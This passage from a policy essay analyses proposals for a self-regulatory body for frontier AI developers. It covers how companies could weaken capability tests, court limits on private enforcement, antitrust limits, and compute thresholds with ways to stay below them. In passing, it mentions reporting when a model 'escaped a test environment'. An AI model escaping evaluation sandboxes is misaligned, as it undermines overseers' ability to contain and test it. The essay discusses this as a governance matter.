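One such detail is the number of attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. A test that allows one attempt will detect the ability 20% of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%. Company R could support the rule in public but argue for a single attempt on grounds of cost, which would leave the test with little value. The SRO's staff would have to notice this, or an outsider would have to raise it during the public comment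 period.

If the draft survives with ten attempts, Company R can try to defeat it on the board, where the industry governors may need only one independent to vote with them. After that it can lobby the White House, because the supervisor has to approve the rule and answers to the president. It can also challenge the rule in court.

Once the rule is in force, delay hurts Company R because nobody may use its model until it passes. The company can dispute a result, first with the SRO's staff and then on appeal. If it deploys the model before it passes, the SRO can impose stricter monitoring or extra tests, and the supervisor can suspend the model and impose a substantial fine. The supervisor can act even if the SRO is unwilling to. Its power to suspend is much weaker if Company R has published the model's weights.

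In its early years, Google's FARO would be less strict with Company R. The company would certify that it had followed its own framework. If that framework set a high threshold for hacking ability, the company could certify this truthfully and release the model on time.

### The same rule in the labs' own body

The Standards Authority could probably adopt the rule much faster, since it would not need an agency's approval or have to invite public comment. But Company R might never join. Meta and xAI are not founders, and no law would force them to follow a private body's standard.

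If Company R is one of the three founders, it has a good chance of blocking the rule. Its objection alone would be enough if the body works by consensus. Under majority voting, Company R could lose two to one, but it could then threaten to leave, and the other two founders might well accept the single-attempt test to keep it in.

Company R could also vote for the strong version and ignore it later. The body might then expel the company or stop recognizing its auditor, which could hurt Company R if large customers or insurers had started to ask for the body's approval. Otherwise Company R would lose some reputation but still release on schedule.

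A private body could still make cheating easier to detect. In the two-lab example, lasting cooperation depended on each lab noticing when the other cheated. Auditors could provide some of that information by running the same cyber test at every lab and telling the other members about failures. But the founders would have to agree to share the results, and a lab about to fail the test has the strongest reason to refuse.

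### Capture and the small number of members

One kind of capture that critics fear is developers writing weak rules for themselves. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the labs' expertise should inform federal rules, but it objects to letting those who might gain from weak oversight write them. It wants the government to have final authority over the standards. A supervised self-regulatory organization could meet that condition if the agency overseeing it used its power to rewrite rules, but the Standards Authority could not.

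A FINRA-style body could also let the largest developers write rules that suit them and hurt everyone else. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them.

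Thomas answers the second fear by arguing that compliance costs little compared with the billions of dollars already needed to train frontier models. He would also let the supervisor decide which developers the rules cover. Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who wrote in the Washington Examiner, agrees that members should not make that decision. These are good answers for a supervised body, but the Standards Authority has no supervisor to decide whom the rules cover, so Gomez's complaint is harder to dismiss there.

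Thomas responds to the objection about weak rules by arguing that technology companies already have enormous influence over AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see, and that an SRO would move the bargaining into a formal, public process. But a company could use that process and still lobby. His other safeguards, the independent majority and the supervisor's power to impose a rule, answer the objection better.

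How the body is funded may matter more than who sits on its board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that board members who represent the public can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

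Their remedy is to split the work three ways from the start. Organizations with no AI industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organization RAND working alongside the Center for Democracy and Technology, would run the tests.

None of the proposals in the table would guarantee that separation. Thomas's levy would dilute each developer's influence, but AI developers would still pay the people who write the rules. He prefers industry funding because Congress can cut a regulator's budget in any year, which is a real danger. But writing a standard costs far less than running large-scale tests, so a modest public grant or endowment might be enough to keep industry money out of standard-writing, where it could do the most harm.

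Expulsion is a weak threat in a body with perhaps a dozen members, but Thomas argues that having so few members makes supervision easier. The SEC has to follow rule changes from many organizations, and the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas an agency could watch a dozen AI developers closely. Close supervision would make breaches easier to find, but it would not help the agency punish them.

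Thomas also expects rivals to want each other scrutinized, since each finds some rules cheaper to follow than its competitors do. But they might instead be lenient with each other, especially if they all expect to fail a test eventually. In that case, the supervisor's power to bring its own cases matters most, because it doesn't depend on the members' willingness to enforce the rules.

### Access and secrets

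Even an evaluator whose funding doesn't compromise it can see only what developers show it. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They want each developer to commit money and access together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either, and to include models in internal use. The Standards Authority could arrange this by contract immediately, and whether its founders do so will be an early sign of how serious they are.

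Access on that scale would make the body one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, because it would hold unreleased models or findings from every leading lab. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish. If the imagined cyber test revealed a new way into a common type of bank network, the full result would help attackers.

Nguyen and colleagues would therefore settle the rules on secrecy before the first such finding. They expect officials to classify more and more unless the limits are fixed. Ratings would be public, reports to the labs would be confidential, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues also want board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since foreign regulators and the public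 may not trust a body that answers only to American companies. The three levels of secrecy make that easier, because board members without clearances could still see the ratings.

### Who would supervise it

The SEC has more experience overseeing SROs than any other agency, and it has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to them. FERC has similar authority over NERC, the electricity regulator, although Kahn calls the SEC the only federal agency with such authority. The SEC lacks the technical staff and the arrangements for classified work needed to judge a model's biological or cyber risks, so it could approve the imagined cyber rule without knowing that the number of attempts mattered.

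The supervisor could borrow expertise from CAISI, the government's testing centre. Thomas would go further and turn the part of CAISI that tests frontier models into the supervisor. It would stay within the Commerce Department but be separate from NIST. In April he wanted a new agency, but he now thinks this would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. Hoefer also leans towards putting the supervisor in Commerce.

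CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Kahn writes that the centre is believed to have lost influence in power struggles over AI policy. It would need stable leadership and a larger staff before it could credibly overrule the companies.

Moving the job to a different agency would not remove politics. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the SRO's board for independence. The board could protect individual decisions from political pressure, but it could do much less to protect new rules, because the supervisor has to approve them. A president who disliked the cyber rule could have the agency reject it. The courts could then ask the agency for its reasons,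 but the test might be out of date by the time they ruled.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the voluntary tests had worked well enough to become compulsory. The companies funding the body might keep finding reasons to wait, and honest evaluators might hesitate too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of frontier testing. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and a certificate may no longer describe a system accurately a month after it is issued.

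Bengio demanded a clear roadmap to mandatory rules in response to this risk, but he did not propose a date. A fixed date would stop the voluntary stage from continuing indefinitely, but it could turn an immature test into law. Bengio also called for independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

Lawmakers could reduce that risk by introducing duties at different times. Developers might have to submit their models to the cyber test from a fixed date, with the results marked as provisional, and face a pass mark only after evaluators had compared several rounds of results. Hoefer would also have any compulsory regime expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. Lawmakers could then close a body that had become a cartel, but companies that disliked the rules could wait for them to expire.

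Setting any of these dates would take an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, until then, the government could make federal contracts conditional on meeting standards written by the body and approved by CAISI. A developer could still refuse, but it would lose the government as a customer.

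## Whether a private body can lawfully bind AI companies

Congress could require every frontier developer to join a standards body, but it could not simply give the members power over one another. The Constitution limits how private organizations may use government authority, and antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Courts are still divided on some of these limits.

### Who may write the rules

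Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not give a private organization governmental power without supervising how it is used. The leading cases concern coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and mine workers negotiate wages and hours that would bind smaller producers, calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court accepted this arrangement in 1940, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains.

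If Congress required Meta and xAI to obey rules written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it would repeat the first coal law. Thomas's supervised SRO is much closer to the second coal law. The doctrine doesn't affect the labs' planned Standards Authority while membership is voluntary, because the body would have no government power.

The government need not examine a private body's proposals closely before approving them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company work out the figures behind a telecoms levy because the Federal Communications Commission set the final rate. It was enough that the company's proposals needed the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given". An AI supervisor with too few engineers to understand a hacking test could therefore probably approve it without violating the Constitution, though good supervision would require much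 more.

The agency must, however, be free to disagree with the private body. When Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority in 2020, it told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve any of the private authority's rules that were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC had no power to question the authority's judgement. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against this arrangement in 2022. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, a power borrowed from the law on FINRA, and the same court accepted the change.

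An AI statute could copy that clause. Copying the electricity model instead would be risky, because FERC can send NERC's standards back but can't rewrite them.

### Who may punish a developer

Enforcement is harder to fix. The racing authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, fine people and sue them without asking the FTC first. In one case, its investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. The authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months.

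An administrative judge and then the FTC can review such penalties, but Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, held for the Fifth Circuit in June that this review comes too late. By then the private body has already searched, charged and fined its target, and someone who settles may never reach the agency. Duncan compared the scheme to a city that let car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. The enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines afterwards.

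The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Its judges thought later review was enough, partly because the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to ask permission before bringing a case. Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to step in, and their petitions were pending in September 2026. The Trump administration is defending the racing authority, which the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) describes as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC.

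This split matters for AI because Thomas's SRO could also sanction a developer before the supervisor heard the case. The supervisor's power to bring its own cases may not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, which also asked whether the agency could stop the private body's cases. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters in Texas and could probably sue there. A safer statute would let the supervisor halt or take over any investigation and require the SRO to get the supervisor's approval before charging anyone.

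FINRA's own case is narrower. Alpine Securities, a brokerage facing expulsion, argued that FINRA's whole disciplinary system was unconstitutional. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business long before any review. But the court let the disciplinary proceeding continue, according to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers*. As FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) pointed out, the judges did not reach several of Alpine's broader arguments and held that it had forfeited others. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, after the Justice Department called it an "especially poor vehicle" for deciding the issue (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025)).

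For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to expulsion is being barred from releasing a model. A frontier model may be commercially outdated within months, so winning an appeal a year later would do little good. The *Alpine* reasoning suggests that an SRO could run the test and report a failure, but that a federal agency should review the result before the model is barred from the market.

That review takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons for using an SRO. The Cato Institute sees this as the central weakness, since "the constitutional cure threatens the underlying justification". It proposes that agencies face fixed deadlines and that Congress decide whether a developer could release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. It would also split the job among several private evaluators, each attached to an agency with relevant expertise, such as the Department of Health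 and Human Services for biological risks. The evaluators would test and audit, while the agencies kept the power to punish.

Several small bodies would each have less of the coercive power that would concern a court. But one model can pose both biological and cyber risks, so its developer might need clearance from two bodies and two agencies. The plan's deadlines are more useful than its use of several bodies.

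### The president's control over the supervisor

The more control a federal agency has over the SRO, the more it matters who controls the agency. For 90 years, Congress could bar the president from dismissing the heads of some regulatory commissions without a cause such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ended that protection for the FTC by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it.

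The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, citing its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

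Congress can still make an agency harder to dominate. It could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party. But these rules require a commission, and Thomas's supervisor would be part of the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. A supermajority rule could also deadlock the supervisor when it had to make a decision about a dangerous model.

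Thomas relies on the SRO's board for independence, which works only if courts agree that the SRO is private and the president therefore cannot dismiss its board. In 1995, the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress had created it by statute to serve public aims and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. In a second Amtrak case in 2015, the Court also considered who set the railway's mission and supervised its budget.

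Under Thomas's plan, a federal agency would approve the SRO's budget and could veto candidates for its board. Each of these powers would make the SRO look better supervised under the nondelegation doctrine but more like a government agency under the Amtrak cases. If a court decided that it was a government agency, its governors would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires, and the president could probably dismiss them. The best protection against such a ruling is to let the members and sitting governors choose the board, as Thomas proposes. The Fifth Circuit treated the racing authority as private because the government did not appoint its directors.

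Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that no such drafting can succeed, because people who enforce federal law must be appointed as federal officers even if they work for a private company. On that view, FINRA is already unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which favours free markets and has made the same argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the Supreme Court adopted the argument, Congress would have to rebuild securities regulation as well as abandon the plan for AI.

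### Agreements between rivals

A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November, faces little antitrust risk, but rivals that agree to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can't justify such an agreement simply by showing that it made the public safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

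An agreement by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to each hold back new models for a month would run into the same problem, because it would make customers wait for better products. A shared test is much safer legally if each company decides for itself what to do with the result. The labs' legal position would be weaker if they also persuaded cloud providers to refuse models from companies outside the group.

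The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas brokerages and refused to say why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate its members did not excuse it from antitrust law when it gave the brokerages no notice or hearing. Fair procedures would help a private AI body defend itself, but they would not make an agreement to delay releases lawful.

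Authorities also have reason to be suspicious of safety cooperation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. AI developers could likewise use a common testing standard so that none of them had to do more than the least careful member wanted.

*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulatory organizations, treats antitrust as the central legal limit on private governance of AI. Congress could remove this limit by exempting safety coordination from antitrust law. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act in the meantime, a 1950 law that lets the government organize industry for national defence.

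The president would first have to find that conditions exist that might threaten national defence or preparations for it. A federal official would then sponsor talks among the developers on a voluntary agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A developer later sued under antitrust law could defend itself by proving that it had acted to carry out the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this process in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

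A threat from AI-enabled hacking or biological weapons would fit the statute fairly well. But the defence covers only what the government has approved, so the labs could not add a private pact on release dates. The Act offers a way to start a voluntary body, with the White House closely involved, but it provides no way to force developers to join, and an administration that disliked the agreement could end it.

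### Forced disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak, as well as to silence them. Courts most readily uphold disclosure requirements that are factual and uncontroversial. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that losing clients might still owe costs. The requirement only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome.

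In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that two California laws probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on contested subjects. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected to this requirement even though the law would have kept the assessments confidential.

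Under these cases, a duty to report a model's score on a hacking test, or the date it escaped a test environment, seems fairly secure. A duty to publish a judgement about the chance of catastrophe is easier to challenge, although a court might consider biological risk more factual and less political than the definition of hate speech. Lawmakers could make a challenge less likely to succeed by asking for results, methods and incidents, and by letting developers describe risk in their own words. Giving the job to a supervised SRO would not avoid the problem, because a federal agency would have approved the rule and the law would compel members to obey it.

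A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights might also object to release approval under the First Amendment, arguing that a testing requirement unlawfully made it get a licence before speaking. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The comparison with weights is doubtful because they are long lists of numbers that no human can read, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects them.

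### What can begin without Congress

A voluntary body needs no statute, because developers can agree by contract to accept its tests, admit its auditors and pay a set sum if they break its rules. That payment could provide part of the penalty needed in the two-lab example, though courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to any loss. Requiring a payment for releasing a model early would also give good evidence to anyone bringing an antitrust case.

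The federal government can add pressure as a customer, through the purchasing condition Thomas suggests. Such a condition is easiest to defend if it applies only to the models the government is buying. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, and several appeals courts kept the order blocked because federal purchasing law probably did not give the president such broad power. An order telling contractors how to test every model they make, including those they never sell to the government, would invite the same challenge.

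Contracts and purchasing rules can't bind a developer that declines to sign and doesn't need federal business. Compulsory membership, fines on unwilling companies and a general power to block releases all require legislation.

### Whether federal rules would replace state laws

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace, or pre-empt, state rules on AI. It can set minimum standards and let states require more, or it can forbid states to go further. A private standards body cannot displace state law by itself, but its rules sometimes can if a federal agency has approved them. In 2005 the Ninth Circuit held that arbitration rules written by FINRA's predecessor and approved by the SEC overrode California's ethics standards for arbitrators. The rules of a federally supervised AI body might therefore displace parts of state law even if Congress had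 said little about pre-emption.

Developers have long wanted a single set of national rules. In March 2025, Google and OpenAI each asked the White House for federal action to spare them from differing state laws on frontier models. Their complaint is reasonable where two states require different reports about the same incident. *Governing AI Without Agencies* suggests that Congress could later write a self-regulatory body's standards into law and use them to override state rules that conflict or go too far.

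Critics fear, with some reason, that Congress will remove the state laws and put little in their place. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation, without any federal safety standard to replace it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Developers were not united on it, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had opposed it as too blunt.

President Trump tried another way in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. One argument suggested in the order is that state AI laws unlawfully burden commerce between states. That argument became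 harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were outside California.

The executive order did not itself displace California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A future federal law could safely replace the overlapping reports they require with a single one. If it also barred states from imposing stronger safety duties, the quality of the federal standard would matter far more, because no state could make up for a weak one.

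## Which developers and models a baseline would cover

A federal standard binds only the developers that its definitions cover. Legislators can base those definitions on how much computation went into a model, how much money its developer earns or spends, or what the model can do. Existing laws and proposals combine these criteria in different ways.

### The threshold clauses

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026) share their main definitions almost word for word. The European Union's test is in Article 51 of its AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*). Anthropic (2026) proposed its own thresholds in June, and Thomas proposed his in July.

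| Rule | Training computation, in operations | Money | Route to models below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | For the full duties, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | New legislation |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | Measured capability, or designation by the Commission |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ | Also AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Possibly a capability threshold later |
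| Thomas's proposal | 10²⁶ or more | None | Case-by-case designation |

Under the two state laws, a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large" one if its revenue is high enough. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, while smaller ones have fewer duties. The laws cover a company once it starts a training run meant to pass the threshold, even if the model isn't finished. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a rich parent company can't avoid the duties of a large developer by putting its lab in a small subsidiary.

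In Europe, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though its developer can try to show otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, and it can change the threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. An earlier draft of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definitions. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

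Computation is a useful test because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using it as the first trigger for this reason, and using evaluations to adjust the threshold over time. A compute threshold would also exempt most of the industry, since only a few companies can afford a frontier training run.

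Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover roughly six times as many models as a threshold of 10²⁶. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House a month earlier, was not among the three. It may have needed less computation, or Epoch may have lacked the information to estimate it. Outsiders usually have to guess how much computation a model needed, so a law that relies on that figure also needs a way to make developers disclose it to a regulator.

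A revenue test is easier to check but misses a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing. Under SB 53, such a company could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and have only the shorter list of duties. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers too. Under that bill, the start-up might have no duties.

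A threshold based on measured capability comes closest to what legislators are worried about. The White House's unpublished vetting process seems to use a version of this. The Center for American Progress describes the models that process covers as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That standard rises automatically with the frontier, but this means a model that could help make a biological weapon could lose coverage when a rival releases a better one, even though it is still as dangerous as before.

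A fixed capability threshold would avoid that problem but would depend on tests that Nguyen and colleagues consider scientifically unsettled. A developer would also have to test its model to find out whether the law required it to test. A developer that wanted to avoid being covered could test half-heartedly and report a low score.

### One model, two thresholds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters, the ones it uses to process each token (a word or part of a word). The training data contains 30 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, about two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it:

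6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is well above the EU's threshold but has used only 36% of the computation that would bring it under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The developer then spends another 7 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards its successes:

3.6 × 10²⁵ + 7 × 10²⁵ = 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations

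Both state laws count the computation a developer uses for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications," so the model has now crossed their threshold. Two thirds of its computation came after the original run, and it would still be below the threshold if the laws counted only that run.

The model exceeds the threshold by only 6%, and the estimate is not that precise. If the developer had recorded 6 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ and neither law would cover the model. A regulator therefore needs detailed rules on what to count. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) offer two methods of estimating the total, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

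The example gets harder if the first developer publishes the weights and a second company does the reinforcement learning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. A third of 3.6 × 10²⁵ is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which the second company would easily exceed, though its obligations would cover only the modification.

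California's law is less clear. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and neither company has used that much on its own. A regulator could argue that the first company's computation counts toward the second's total. If a court disagreed, the finished model could pass the threshold without either company having a frontier developer's duties.

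### Staying below the line

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who found four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while keeping its training computation below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, enlarge a model it already has, or let the finished model do more computation each time someone uses it.

None of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* surveys counts the computation a model uses when it reasons longer about a problem. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 does about a hundred times as much computation and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, but its size under those rules stays the same.

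Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is another way to get comparable capabilities with much less computation. New York's legislators tried to address it in the RAISE Act after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. An earlier version of the bill covered distilled models that had used at least $5 million of computation, but the final version does not. CSIS points out that a clause naming distillation would not have covered small, powerful models made in other ways.

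Governor Gavin Newsom raised the same problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, SB 53's more demanding predecessor. He warned that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The problem grows as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

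That is a good argument against relying on computation alone, but lowering the threshold every year would bring in many harmless models along with the dangerous ones. A power to designate individual models is a better supplement. Thomas would use it against companies "plainly structured to evade the rules", while the EU can designate any model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The broader power would catch more of the dangerous models but also give officials more discretion, which developers have had reason to fear since the Fable 5 shutdown.

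### Whether common standards protect incumbents

A rule that costs every company the same amount is hardest on the smallest, so large developers might welcome common standards because their smaller rivals can't afford them. Thomas replies that training already costs far more than compliance would.

Thomas doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. If it were $5 million a year, to take a purely illustrative figure, a company that spends $5 billion on training would pay 0.1% more. But the European Commission puts the cost of a training run at 10²⁵ operations in the tens of millions, and compliance would add 10% for a developer that spent $50 million. A run at 10²⁶ operations would cost about ten times as much if the price of computation were the same, so compliance would add about 1%. Thomas's reply is therefore sound for his own threshold but much weaker for Europe's.

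A revenue threshold deals with most of the remaining problem, because the same $5 million is less than 1% of revenue for any company above $500 million. California's legislators raised their threshold from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill. New York then adopted the same test in place of one based on computation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Anthropic, one of the incumbents, has also raised its proposed threshold, which a company trying to load costs onto small rivals would have lowered. It now proposes $500 million. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives its July 2025 figure as $100 million.

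A revenue exemption doesn't address Aidan Gomez's "cartel" complaint, which is mainly about control. He published it in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for coordination. Gomez objects to a few market leaders writing the world's safety rules, deciding how fast the technology advances and asking for relief from competition law to do it.

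He offers two precedents. In 1975 the SEC designated three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules and never published criteria by which another firm could join them. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. In 1985 carmakers in Europe lobbied for a broad exemption from competition law, arguing that modern cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers needed control over who could sell and service them.

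The rating agencies are an apt comparison because a small developer might be able to pay for a safety test and still be shut out if its rivals had chosen the testers and kept the pass criteria vague. But the SEC created the barrier in the rating agencies' case, so the example also counts against a government-approved body that lacks clear rules for entry. Approving any evaluator that meets published criteria would remove much of the danger. Gomez has an interest in the outcome because Cohere competes with the companies he criticizes, but that doesn't make his history wrong.

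Exempting small companies also denies them a say in rules they will have to follow if they grow. Thomas wants start-ups that train frontier models to be full members of his SRO, because members vote on the rules. The exemption may also leave out real dangers. According to SB 53's own findings, smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and California may then need another law.

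### Open-weight and foreign models

Developers cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has a copy can retrain the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the computation needed for fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of that used in the original training. For the model in the example, that is under 3.6 × 10²³ operations, far below the one-third of the original computation that would create obligations in Europe. Someone could weaken the model's safeguards this way without crossing any of the thresholds in the table.

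SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat publishing weights as deployment, because they define deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying". But the duties fall on the developer. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If a Chinese developer has no staff or property in the United States, New York may have no practical way to collect a fine from it. An American company could sell access to that developer's model and have no duties under either law.

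One way to reach foreign developers is through their suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests selling the most advanced chips only to developers that accept oversight. This restriction would do little to control models whose weights are already public, or developers that can train on older or domestically made chips.

Thomas would put the duties on companies that American courts can reach. Cloud hosts, resellers and other deployers could not offer a foreign closed model unless the SRO had certified the version they were providing. The supervising agency would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. If a model failed, its submitter could propose a fix and pay for another test. Deployers could use an open-weight model only if it was registered, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned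 their copy to weaken the safeguards or increase dangerous capabilities. Foreign developers would get no vote, partly because their staff could not obtain the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

Businesses that want to stay within the law would probably comply, and Thomas thinks they account for most use and much of the risk. He admits that blocking won't stop a determined individual. The people most likely to misuse a model can download it privately or work from another country, and they would never sign an attestation.

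The registry would also have to decide whether to test open-weight models with their safeguards on or removed. With the safeguards on, evaluators would learn little from a pass about what a model could do after cheap retraining. Removing them would be more realistic, but the most capable models might then fail permanently, since no fix to the safeguards would help. The registry would then become a ban on strong open-weight models in American business, and such a ban would have powerful opponents. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that most of the biggest AI companies, though not Anthropic, signed a July letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang in support of open-weight models.

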